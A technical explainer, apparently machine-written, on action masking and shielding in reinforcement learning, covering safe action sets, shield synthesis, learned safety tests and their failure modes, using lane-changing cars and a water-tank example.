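# Pruning unsafe actions in reinforcement learning: before or after the agent chooses

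## The problem and the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. Many agents pick from a short, fixed list of actions. For example, a program that changes lanes on a motorway needs only three: keep the lane, go left or go right. A safety mechanism can remove an action from the list when that action would be dangerous in the current state. Researchers usually call this action masking or shielding.

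The mechanism can remove unsafe actions before or after the agent chooses. In preprocessing, the mechanism identifies the safe actions and the agent chooses among them. In postprocessing, the agent chooses or ranks its actions freely, and the mechanism then executes the highest-ranked safe action or a substitute. If the agent has finished learning and always takes its top-ranked action, both methods usually lead to the same action. During learning, their results can differ, because pruning affects which actions the agent tries, which rewards it sees and what future it expects when it estimates an action's value.

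### A driving agent with three actions

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

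*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-changing agent of this kind. The state describes the agent's car and the vehicles around it, and the actions are the three above. A simpler controller handles acceleration and the distance to the car in front, so the agent chooses only the lane. The reward at each step is 1 minus the gap between actual and desired speed, divided by the desired speed, so a car travelling at 24 metres per second when the desired speed is 30 earns 0.8.

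A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and decisions two seconds apart, a reward ten seconds away is multiplied by $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the largest Q-value.

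Q-learning estimates those values from experience. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the expression in the large brackets is the learning target. Say the car is stuck behind a lorry, the current estimate for "left" is 5, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent goes left, earns 0.8, and finds itself in a state whose best Q-value is 6. The target is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.2$, and the estimate for "left" moves from 5 to 5.12. The maximum runs over all three actions in the new state, so the target may rest on a manoeuvre that a safety mechanism would never let through. (Constrained Q-learning, the method that Kalweit and colleagues propose, takes the maximum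 over the safe actions only.)

A table of Q-values is impractical for traffic, where speeds and distances vary continuously. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent stores its past transitions in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, computes the learning target for each transition, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between estimate and target. The Q-values used to compute the targets come from a second, slowly changing copy of the network, called the target network. Without this copy, every adjustment to the network's weights would also shift the targets.

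The agent also has to try actions that do not currently look best, because some may be better than it estimates. This is called exploration. In exploitation, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give exploration as one reason why ordinary reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee while the agent learns. The agent must act to discover consequences, some of which are harmful.

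On-policy methods learn from experience collected with the agent's most recent policy, while off-policy methods can use experience from any source. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action was taken next in the data. Kalweit and colleagues relied on this in their simulator experiments, where every agent trained on the same fixed batch of 500,000 transitions from a randomly exploring driver. The distinction matters for pruning because a mechanism that swaps one action for another produces experience that did not come from the agent's own policy.

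### The safe action set

A constraint is a function $c(s,a)$ that puts a number on taking action $a$ in state $s$, together with a threshold $\beta$. The action satisfies the constraint if $c(s,a) \le \beta$. With several constraints $c_1, \dots, c_N$, each one allows its own set of actions, and the safe action set is the intersection:

$$S(s) = \{a \in \mathcal{A} : c_k(s,a) \le \beta_k \text{ for every } k\}$$

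In the driving example, one constraint signal is 1 if a lane change would be unsafe given the predicted movement of nearby vehicles, and 0 otherwise. Another is 1 if the change would take the car off the road. With a threshold of 0, only actions that score 0 on both are allowed. Kalweit and colleagues add a keep-right rule modelled on German traffic law. If the gaps ahead in the car's own lane and in the lane to its right both exceed ten seconds, the only permitted action is "right". "Safe" here therefore means only that an action passes the test, which may cover driving etiquette as well as collisions.

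Suppose a car is in the middle lane with another vehicle alongside on the left. The collision constraint allows "keep lane" and "right". If both gaps ahead are long, the keep-right rule allows only "right", so the intersection contains only "right". If there is also a fast car just behind in the right-hand lane, the collision constraint allows only "keep lane" while the keep-right rule still allows only "right", so the intersection is empty. Such a state is called a dead end, and the designer has to decide in advance how to handle it. Kalweit and colleagues treat driving straight on as always safe and give the collision constraint priority over the others.

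The safety test is a function that takes a state and an action and returns safe or unsafe. Most of the work is in building a good test, usually from a model of how the environment can evolve. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires that the test never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. The safe action set in this strict sense can therefore be smaller than the set of actions that would do no harm.

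When the list of actions is finite, the mechanism can apply the safety test to each one and keep those that pass. For the lane-changing car, that takes three tests per decision. Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, cannot be listed this way. Krasowski and colleagues describe action projection for these cases, which solves an optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. They note that "closest" may have no meaning for discrete actions. It is hard to say, for example, whether "keep lane" or "right" is meaningfully closer to "left". The practical options for discrete actions are therefore to mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace them afterwards.

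### Penalties in the reward

An alternative is to leave every action available and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. This form of reward shaping needs no model of the environment and may be enough where an occasional mistake does little harm, but it does not by itself prevent violations.

Because the penalty comes after the unsafe action, an agent that learns about danger only through its reward needs examples of dangerous lane changes that it or another driver has made. Other rewards can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose an unsafe lane change causes a collision once in a thousand tries, the penalty for a collision is 100, and the change brings an extra 0.3 of speed reward on average. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so an agent that maximises return will make the change. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the decision, but a designer who does not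 know the probability of a collision cannot tell how large the penalty must be.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found the problem in a simulation where the agent has to keep a bouncing ball in play. Each hit cost 1 and letting the ball die cost 1,000. The learned strategy was near-optimal on cost, at about 48 hits in two minutes, but still not safe. In further experiments on this and other systems, they tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it.

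The lane-changing experiments point to a different difficulty, which is that the weights are hard to set. Kalweit and colleagues sampled 50 combinations of penalty weights for lane changes and for not driving on the right. The resulting agents either drove fast with many violations, or committed few violations and drove slowly. (These were violations of comfort and keep-right rules. The collision constraint stayed on as a hard filter throughout, so the result says nothing about crashes.)

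Penalties can work in principle. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal controller avoid failure whenever failure is avoidable and remain optimal for the original constrained task. Any larger penalty has the same effect. The paper also cites a benchmark in which penalty methods beat a dedicated constrained algorithm and found controllers that satisfied the constraints.

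But the theorem is about the optimal controller, which a learning agent lacks for most of its time. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing an enormous one can spoil exploration or make the problem hard to solve numerically. The guarantee is also weaker for policies that are random by design. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the analysis to entropy-regularised learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. There, a large enough penalty secures only δ-safety, a relaxed version of the constraint with a tolerance δ above zero. The main argument for pruning is that it avoids these problems, because the agent cannot take an action that has been removed, however badly it has estimated that action's value.

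### Where the pruning sits and when it is on

Researchers often conflate two questions about pruning. The first is whether it happens before or after the agent chooses an action. The second is whether it is used during training, only at deployment, or both.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield as a component that engineers compute beforehand from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. In preemptive shielding, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, it monitors the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The shield stays on during both training and deployment. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies methods by when they ensure safety.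 Some make every intermediate policy safe, while others ensure safety only once learning has converged and may violate the safety constraints before then.

Most combinations of position and timing have at least one name, and some names cover more than one combination.

| Position | Switched on | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Training and deployment | Preemptive shielding (Alshiekh and colleagues); action masking (Krasowski and colleagues); pre-shielding (Koenighofer and colleagues, Brorholt and colleagues) |
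| After the choice | Training and deployment | Post-posed shielding (Alshiekh and colleagues); action replacement (Krasowski and colleagues); post-shielding (Koenighofer and colleagues) |
| After the choice | Deployment only | Post-shielding (Brorholt and colleagues) |
| Either | Deployment only | Safe policy extraction (Kalweit and colleagues) |
| Either | Training only | No settled name |

The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" have two meanings. Koenighofer and colleagues use them for the shield's position, before or after the agent chooses an action, and their post-shield is active while the agent learns. Brorholt and colleagues use them for timing. Their pre-shield is on from the start of learning, and their post-shield goes on only after learning is over. They report that pre-shielding outperforms post-shielding, meaning that an agent trained with its shield did better than one trained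 without. A reader who assumes the first meaning could take this as evidence for masking unsafe actions over replacing them, but the experiment did not compare the two under equal training conditions.

Safe policy extraction can be described as pruning either before or after the agent chooses, because the agent has already learned its Q-values without any constraints and, at each step, executes the action with the highest Q-value in the safe action set. The car does the same thing whether the agent masks the unsafe actions and then chooses, or goes down the ranking until it reaches a safe one.

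Pruning only during training is the combination to avoid. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even if an agent is punished each time the post-posed shield intercepts an unsafe choice, its final policy may still make unsafe choices. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. Masking has the same problem for a different reason. If the mask always hid "left" in some state, the agent has never gone left there, and its Q-value for "left" is whatever the network happens to output.

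### Limits at every step and limits on an expected total

The constraints so far apply to each decision separately, but much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning sets a limit on a total over many decisions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use over a trip must stay below what the battery holds, a limit that no single action breaks.

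The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with one or more cost functions alongside the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out its most popular form, which bounds the expected discounted sum of costs over an episode, and contrast it with a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1:

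$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_h \gamma_c^h\, c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \xi \qquad\text{against}\qquad \mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1 \text{ for every step } h$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\xi$ is the limit. Suppose each unsafe lane change has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted, and the limit on the expected total is 0.1 per trip. A policy can then satisfy the limit by making one unsafe change in every tenth trip, or ten in a single trip out of a hundred. A limit of 0 at every step rules out both policies.

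The expected total is popular partly because it has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can combine reward and cost in one weighted sum and adjust the weight as it learns (a Lagrangian method). It suits constraints on fuel and wear. Zhao and colleagues argue that many of the constraints that matter in practice must instead hold at every step. Their example is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, since a low average cost does not undo a breakage.

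A tight enough limit on the expected total also limits the probability that a trip includes any unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a penalty of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most 0. Without discounting, the penalties over the $T+1$ steps of a trip add up to the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$. The expected number of unsafe states is therefore at most $\delta$, so the probability of meeting any is also at most $\delta$. The converse does not hold. With $\delta = 0.1$, a policy that spends ten steps in unsafe states on 5 per cent of trips, and none on the rest, meets the probability limit but has an expected count of 0.5.

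Pruning suits limits that apply at every step, because each action is either in the safe action set or outside it. A limit on an expected total is harder to enforce by pruning, because whether one more lane change would keep the total within the limit depends on what the policy does afterwards, which a safety test has to forecast. Authors use the term CMDP for processes with either kind of limit. Kalweit and colleagues use it for a process with a list of constraints on single decisions, to which they add limits on sums over the next few seconds.

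## Deciding which actions are safe

An action's immediate result is not enough to show that it is safe, even when a limit applies at every step. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a cliff 50 metres away. It cannot turn, it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and it makes one decision a second. If it keeps its speed for one more second, it is still on the road, 30 metres from the edge, and has broken no rule. But it needs 40 metres to stop, so every action it has left takes it over the cliff. Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. It must keep the car out of every state from which the fall is unavoidable, and the car reaches those states well before anything abnormal happens.

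### Keeping a safe action available

The remedy is to add a condition about the future. An action belongs to the safe action set only if it satisfies the constraints itself and every state that could follow still has a safe action:

$$a \in S(s) \;\Rightarrow\; c_k(s,a) \le \beta_k \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } S(s') \neq \emptyset \text{ for every possible next state } s'$$

This condition supports a proof by induction. Suppose the starting state has at least one safe action. The mechanism lets only safe actions through, so the first step violates nothing and ends in a state that again has a safe action. The same reasoning covers the second step and every later one. The proof must cover every possible next state, however unlikely, because it fails if even one of them has no safe action.

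The condition refers to $S$ on both sides, so more than one $S$ can satisfy it. Even a test that rejected every action would satisfy it, though the starting state would then have no safe action. Engineers want the largest $S$ that meets the condition, and with finitely many states a program can find it by elimination. The program starts with every action that satisfies the constraints now, then removes any action that could lead to a state with no actions left. This may leave other states with no actions, so the program repeats the pass until it finds nothing more to remove.

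For the car, a formula replaces the search. Let $v$ be the speed, $d$ the distance to the cliff and $b$ the braking rate. As long as $v^2/2b \le d$, the car can still stop in time, and braking preserves that inequality. Keeping the same speed for $\tau$ seconds uses up $v\tau$ metres, so it is safe exactly when

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

At 20 metres per second, the left-hand side is 20 + 40 = 60, so the test passes "keep speed" at 60 metres from the edge and rejects it at 50. The test works because braking is a fallback in every state it allows. Kalweit and colleagues also rely on a fallback, driving straight on, which they assume is always safe. Their car can therefore never run out of permitted actions, but the induction holds only if that assumption is true.

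### Computing a shield from a specification

Few systems have such a simple formula. Alshiekh and colleagues instead have a program solve a game to determine which actions are safe. They illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, and the controller operates only the inlet valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open and nothing when closed. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield needs only these facts about the water and the valve. The agent learns by trial and error how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is not known in advance.

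The computation has five steps.

1. Engineers write the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "at every moment" and $X$ means "at the next moment". The rule $G((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}))$ requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A program translates the rules into a specification automaton, a finite machine that follows the observations and actions and enters an error state when they break a rule. For the tank, it has to keep track of how long the valve has held its setting.
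2. Engineers describe the environment in a second automaton, the abstraction. It leaves out probabilities and gives only what can happen, such as how far the level can move in a second with the valve open or closed. It can be coarse, but it must allow everything that the real system can do.
3. The program combines the two automata into a safety game, in which each state pairs a state of the specification with a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks an observation and the controller then picks an action. The controller loses if play ever reaches the error state.
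4. The program computes the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The elimination procedure above does this.
5. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows the actions that keep play inside the winning region. With $\delta$ as the game's transition function, these are

$$\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$$

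Preemptive and post-posed shields both work from this set.

Anyone can check the resulting thresholds for the tank by hand. The level is counted in whole litres, and levels 1 to 99 are safe. If the valve opens at level $L$, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and none flow out, which adds 6 litres. The shield therefore allows opening only if $L + 6 \le 99$, which means up to level 93. If the valve closes at level $L$, the worst case is an outflow of 1 litre a second with no inflow, which removes 3 litres. Closing is safe only if $L - 3 \ge 1$, which means from level 4 upwards.

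Closing the valve at level 3 does no harm for two seconds. The level could fall to 2 and then to 1, and the tank would run dry in the third second, while the valve was still locked shut. A test that checked only the first two seconds would have passed the action as safe.

The induction also requires a safe action once the three seconds are up. If the level has risen to 99, the controller can close the valve, and the level cannot rise further. If it has fallen to 1, the controller can open the valve, and the level cannot fall further because at least 1 litre a second comes in and at most 1 goes out. The thresholds apply only to changing the setting, so a valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for another second at any level up to 97.

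The game for the tank has 602 states, most of them winning, after the program merges all error states into one and all states where the environment has departed from the abstraction into another. Computing the shield took less than a second, and in the experiment the learners reached an optimal policy sooner with the shield than without it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield has minimum interference. For every action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which taking the action leads to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that fits the abstraction. The action may still be safe in the real environment, and a coarser abstraction, though easier to write, blocks more actions. For example, if the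 real outflow never exceeded half a litre a second, closing the valve at level 3 would leave at least 1.5 litres, but a shield built on the 0-to-1 abstraction would still block it.

The computation grows with the size of the product of the two automata. The abstraction omits details of the environment that don't affect safety, so they add no computation, but each relevant part multiplies the number of states. Two tanks that drew on a shared supply would need a joint shield, and the game would have roughly 360,000 states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes an online alternative that avoids computing the shield for every state in advance by evaluating actions over a finite lookahead as the system runs. The lookahead has to be long enough, since in the tank example the induction fails with a horizon of two seconds.

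### Predicting what other road users will do

Worst-case reasoning works poorly in traffic because hardly any manoeuvre is safe if the abstraction allows every other driver to swerve at any moment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the unconditional guarantee of classic shields as often too conservative, and instead uses shields that guarantee safety with a chosen probability.

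Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, apply probabilistic prediction to a car turning at a junction without signs. The agent can wait, or go with one of three accelerations (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared). An exact test would have to check every combination of moves by every vehicle. With four vehicles, three moves each and ten time steps, there are 81 joint moves per step and $81^{10}$ sequences, about $10^{19}$. Isele and colleagues assume that each vehicle commits to one manoeuvre for the whole period, which reduces this to 81 combinations over ten steps. If the test also uses only the most likely manoeuvre for each vehicle, four paths remain, one for each vehicle.

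As implemented, the test assumes that every other car keeps its current speed. It surrounds each detected car with a 2-metre margin for detection error, plus a second margin that grows with time. The second margin is fitted to recorded prediction errors and is intended to cover six standard deviations. The test then simulates all the cars step by step until the agent's car has finished its turn. If the region around the agent's car overlaps another car's region at any step, the test rejects the acceleration being tested. The agent can always wait as a fallback before it enters the junction.

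Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions while training the agent on 20,000 simulated turns. They then tried the trained network on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. The policy also improved on a fixed rule by tending to wait briefly in sparse traffic, where an extra margin has little downside, and to take the first opening in dense traffic.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the tank's. It is based on Chebyshev's inequality, by which any quantity with a finite variance deviates from its mean by $k$ standard deviations or more with probability at most $1/k^2$. Isele and colleagues halve this bound because a deviation matters only if it brings the other car closer. This treats errors in both directions as equally likely. With a margin of three standard deviations, the bound is $1/18$, or 5.6 per cent per vehicle.

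To tighten the bound, they assume that other drivers will steer or brake to avoid a crash. In their example, a measured standard deviation of 5 metres combines 4 metres that the driver controls with 3 metres of noise. A driver who uses two of the controlled deviations to keep clear adds 8 metres to the 15-metre margin, so noise alone would have to cover 23 metres, or about 7.7 standard deviations of the noise. This lowers the bound to about 0.85 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that drivers try to avoid a crash, so the guarantee does not hold for a driver who has not seen the car. For $m$ vehicles, the total bound is the sum of the individual bounds.

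Reachability analysis and theorem proving can provide stronger guarantees. Reachability analysis computes every state that a system could enter under its equations of motion and any disturbance within stated bounds, and rejects an action if any of those states is forbidden. Isele and colleagues avoided it because it tends to require too much computation for problems with many dimensions, such as traffic with several vehicles. Theorem proving moves most of the work to the design stage, when an engineer writes down the equations and uses proof software to prove that a certain inequality stays true if the controller follows a certain rule. The braking condition for the car and the cliff is a small example. It holds for all speeds and distances, and checking it at run time takes a single comparison. However, finding the right inequality takes expertise, and the proof covers only the equations.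 If the road is icy and the real braking rate is 3 instead of 5, the car can go over the edge even though the proof is valid.

### Learning the test from experience

All the tests so far need a model. Without one, the test has to be based on examples of actions that caused harm or that a person or a protective system stopped.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier et al., 2017) describes a program that sits between the agent and the environment. When the agent proposes an action that a human adviser wants to prune, the program returns the same state with a large negative reward instead of executing the action. It also stores the state and action in a table. Once the table contains every catastrophic action, the human can stop watching.

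An adviser can prune safely using estimated Q-values if each estimate is within $\beta$ of the true optimal value. It prunes every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate in that state. This never removes the best action, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. Any other action that remains is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one, with $2\beta$ coming from the rule and $\beta$ from the error in each of the two estimates. With $\beta = 10$, the rule always removes an action whose true value is 200 below the best. Abel and colleagues state the result as a bound on the value of the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers a single choice followed by optimal play. An agent that lost $4\beta$ at every step could lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $40\beta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

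The main experiment used a program in place of the human. The agent played a simplified version of Pong with a speed limit for the paddle, and the program blocked any action that would exceed it. After 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning performed almost as well as one with pruning, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse.

A table works only if the same states come up again. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) replaced the table with a neural network classifier called the Blocker. One of the researchers watched an agent play an Atari game for four and a half hours, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own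 barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, the rate fell from one death per 200 frames to one per 10,000. The Road Runner agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The Pong Blocker was more robust and stopped even an agent that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone.

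The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer never had to recognise a dead end in advance, which the cliff problem requires. The approach also takes a lot of human labour, and they estimated that other Atari games would need years of it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce that labour in robotics. A learned intervention agent decides when to step in, which correction to make and when to hand back control, while a human can still take over as a last resort.

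Many machines already reject some unsafe commands, such as one that would overheat a motor, and these rejections can serve as labels. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) trains a DQN agent on them. Ordinary Q-learning learns little from a rejection because the state stays the same and the reward is 0, so the learning target is $\gamma$ times the best Q-value in that same state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rejected action's Q-value ends up only 1 per cent below that of the best action.

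Seurin and colleagues add a second network that predicts which actions the system will accept, and a loss term that pushes the Q-value of each rejected action below those of all the actions predicted to be valid, by a margin of 0.1. They tested the method in a maze with 15 actions, of which only three worked in any given room. Ordinary DQN reached the exit in about 20 per cent of episodes, while the modified agent learned a near-optimal policy and had far fewer actions rejected. The second network only influences the Q-values, and the system's own protection still blocks actions, so a wrong prediction is less harmful than it would be if the method deleted actions outright. They point out that deleting a valid action can damage the policy irreversibly.

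If no human or machine stops the action, the agent has to learn from the accident. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and forbid it from then on. Several agents can share one table, so that after one agent's accident the rest avoid the same mistake. In a grid world with hidden lava, the agent with the table never repeated a mistake, while each of the other algorithms repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Ten agents with a shared table converged about ten times faster than ten with separate tables.

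The method assumes that the states are discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns at once which action was the mistake. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If an agent enters a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to a crash, the mistake was entering the chain. A table that stored only the last action before the crash would block it too late, when no safe alternative remained. To find the cause, Shperberg and colleagues suggest rerunning the episode backwards in a simulator or asking accident investigators.

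Another option is to learn the model and then compute the shield from it. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, record the sequences of actions and observations as a branching tree. An algorithm merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations agree, producing an automaton that replaces the hand-written abstraction. The program updates the automaton during learning and recomputes the shield after each update. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in one situation if that action ended badly in a similar one. Almost all points look alike early on, when there is little data, so Waga and colleagues merge two points only if they share a long continuation, and they treat untried actions as safe.

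The experiments compared the learned shield with unshielded learning and with an earlier method called safe padding, on seven tasks with 30 runs each. The learned shield gave the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a car-racing game, it cut them by about 77 per cent compared with no shield and about 70 per cent compared with safe padding. In a grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the reduction was much smaller, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623. Only 73 per cent of the final controllers' test episodes there were safe, against 80 per cent without a shield, probably because the shield had also blocked some useful exploration. The extra computing time reached two and a half hours on the slowest task.

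Each of these methods gives up part of the guarantee that a synthesised shield provides. A table of catastrophes ensures at best that no mistake happens twice. The Blocker's error rate is measured only on the kinds of state in its training data, and the kinds the agent meets change as it learns. Waga and colleagues prove safety "in the limit", once the agent has explored every action the shield allows and the automaton matches the system. Violations remain possible before then. Their proof also assumes that the system is deterministic once the controller's and the environment's moves are fixed.

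Recent work tries to recover a guarantee for the learning period by tracking the uncertainty in the learned model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a robust MDP, which allows for a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. This matters most for rare events. If an action has done no harm in 50 trials, the simple estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95 per cent confidence interval still extends to about 6 per cent. A shield that allows for the whole interval is safe with high confidence throughout learning, and it becomes less restrictive as data accumulates. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates the model, the shield and the policy together while the agent acts, but it assumes that only the transition probabilities are unknown. It therefore needs the states and possible transitions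 in advance, which is far more prior knowledge than Waga and colleagues start with.

### The two errors of a safety test

A safety test can pass an unsafe action or reject a safe one, and the two errors look different in operation. Passing an unsafe action leads to an accident, or to a dead end that makes one unavoidable, with no intervention logged beforehand. The error is visible but may be rare, so a record without accidents doesn't rule it out. Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions in 20,000 turns, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700. Even that bound holds only if the turns are independent and the agent doesn't change. Learning makes the error more frequent, because an agent that maximises reward returns to any high-reward action that the test wrongly passes.

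If the test rejects a safe action, the error is hard to notice because it causes no visible failure. The system only earns less reward or waits too long at junctions. A high intervention rate (the share of steps on which the mechanism changes the agent's action) can indicate this error, but it may equally mean that the agent often proposes dangerous actions. More experience does not correct the error by itself, because the system never executes the rejected action and so never collects evidence that it is safe.

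A designer who uses a learned safety test can let through fewer dangerous actions by blocking more harmless ones, or the reverse. Saunders and colleagues had the Blocker reject any action whose predicted danger exceeded a threshold. They suggest starting with a threshold so low that it blocks many harmless actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the task. Blocking too much is the more sensible error when a missed catastrophe is far worse than a lost opportunity, as it is in most applications of these methods.

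Excessive caution can cause accidents. Safe padding, which Waga and colleagues used for comparison, treats a state as unsafe if any action there could lead to harm, even when the others are harmless. By this standard, many states have no safe action, and the agent then explores as if it had no protection. Any test strict enough to rule out every action has this problem, because the agent must still act.

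### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The proof behind a synthesised shield holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. A run-time model monitor checks this by comparing each observed change with those the model permits. For example, if the water level falls by 2 litres in one second, the outflow must be above the assumed maximum of 1 litre per second.

The game of Alshiekh and colleagues contains the basis for such a monitor. Play enters a "paradise state" as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. The controller counts as the winner there, since it only has to succeed in environments that fit the abstraction. Every action from this state keeps play in the winning region, so the shield stops blocking anything just when its model has failed. A designer should therefore treat entry into the paradise state as an alarm and provide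 a separate fallback.

The alarm may also come late. Suppose the valve closes at level 4, and a leak has raised the outflow to 2 litres a second. After one second the level is 2, and the monitor detects the mismatch. The tank will be empty a second later unless the fallback reopens the valve, which breaks the three-second rule.

Two papers from 2025 change the shield during operation instead of only raising an alarm. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing shields for assuming that a fixed, hand-made abstraction is correct. Its method repairs the specification when the environment changes, with a formal guarantee that each repair preserves both safety and liveness (the requirement that certain desired things keep happening). *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics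 Shifts* (2025) infers hidden features of the dynamics from recent behaviour. It then filters actions with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set the margin around a new prediction. This reduced violations in simulated tasks outside the training conditions and added a little computing time. The theory bounds the average rate of safety cost, which is weaker than a limit at every step, and the method needs earlier data to start.

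Even when the model is right, faulty perception can give the test the wrong state. If the error has a known limit, the designer can tighten the thresholds to allow for it. For example, if a gauge may be off by 2 litres either way, the shield should forbid opening the valve when the reading is above 91 and closing it when the reading is below 6. Isele and colleagues' 2-metre margin for detection error does the same for cars. Such margins also rule out more safe actions, and they don't help with an object that the sensors miss completely, because there is no detected position to put a margin around.

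A model monitor does not reliably catch sensor faults either. If a gauge sticks at 50 litres, its readings always fit the abstraction. A constant level is possible with the valve open, because 1 litre a second may be coming in and 1 going out, and with the valve closed, because the outflow may be 0. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm, and the shield would let the agent keep the valve open until the tank overflowed.

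## Preprocessing: offering the agent only safe actions

Preprocessing requires little beyond a safety test. At each step, the mechanism runs the test on every action in the current state and records the results as a mask, a list with a 1 for each safe action and a 0 for each unsafe one. The agent then chooses among the actions marked 1. Suppose the lane-changing car has Q-values of 7 for "left", 5 for "keep lane" and 4 for "right", and another vehicle is alongside on the left. The mask is 0, 1, 1, so the car keeps its lane.

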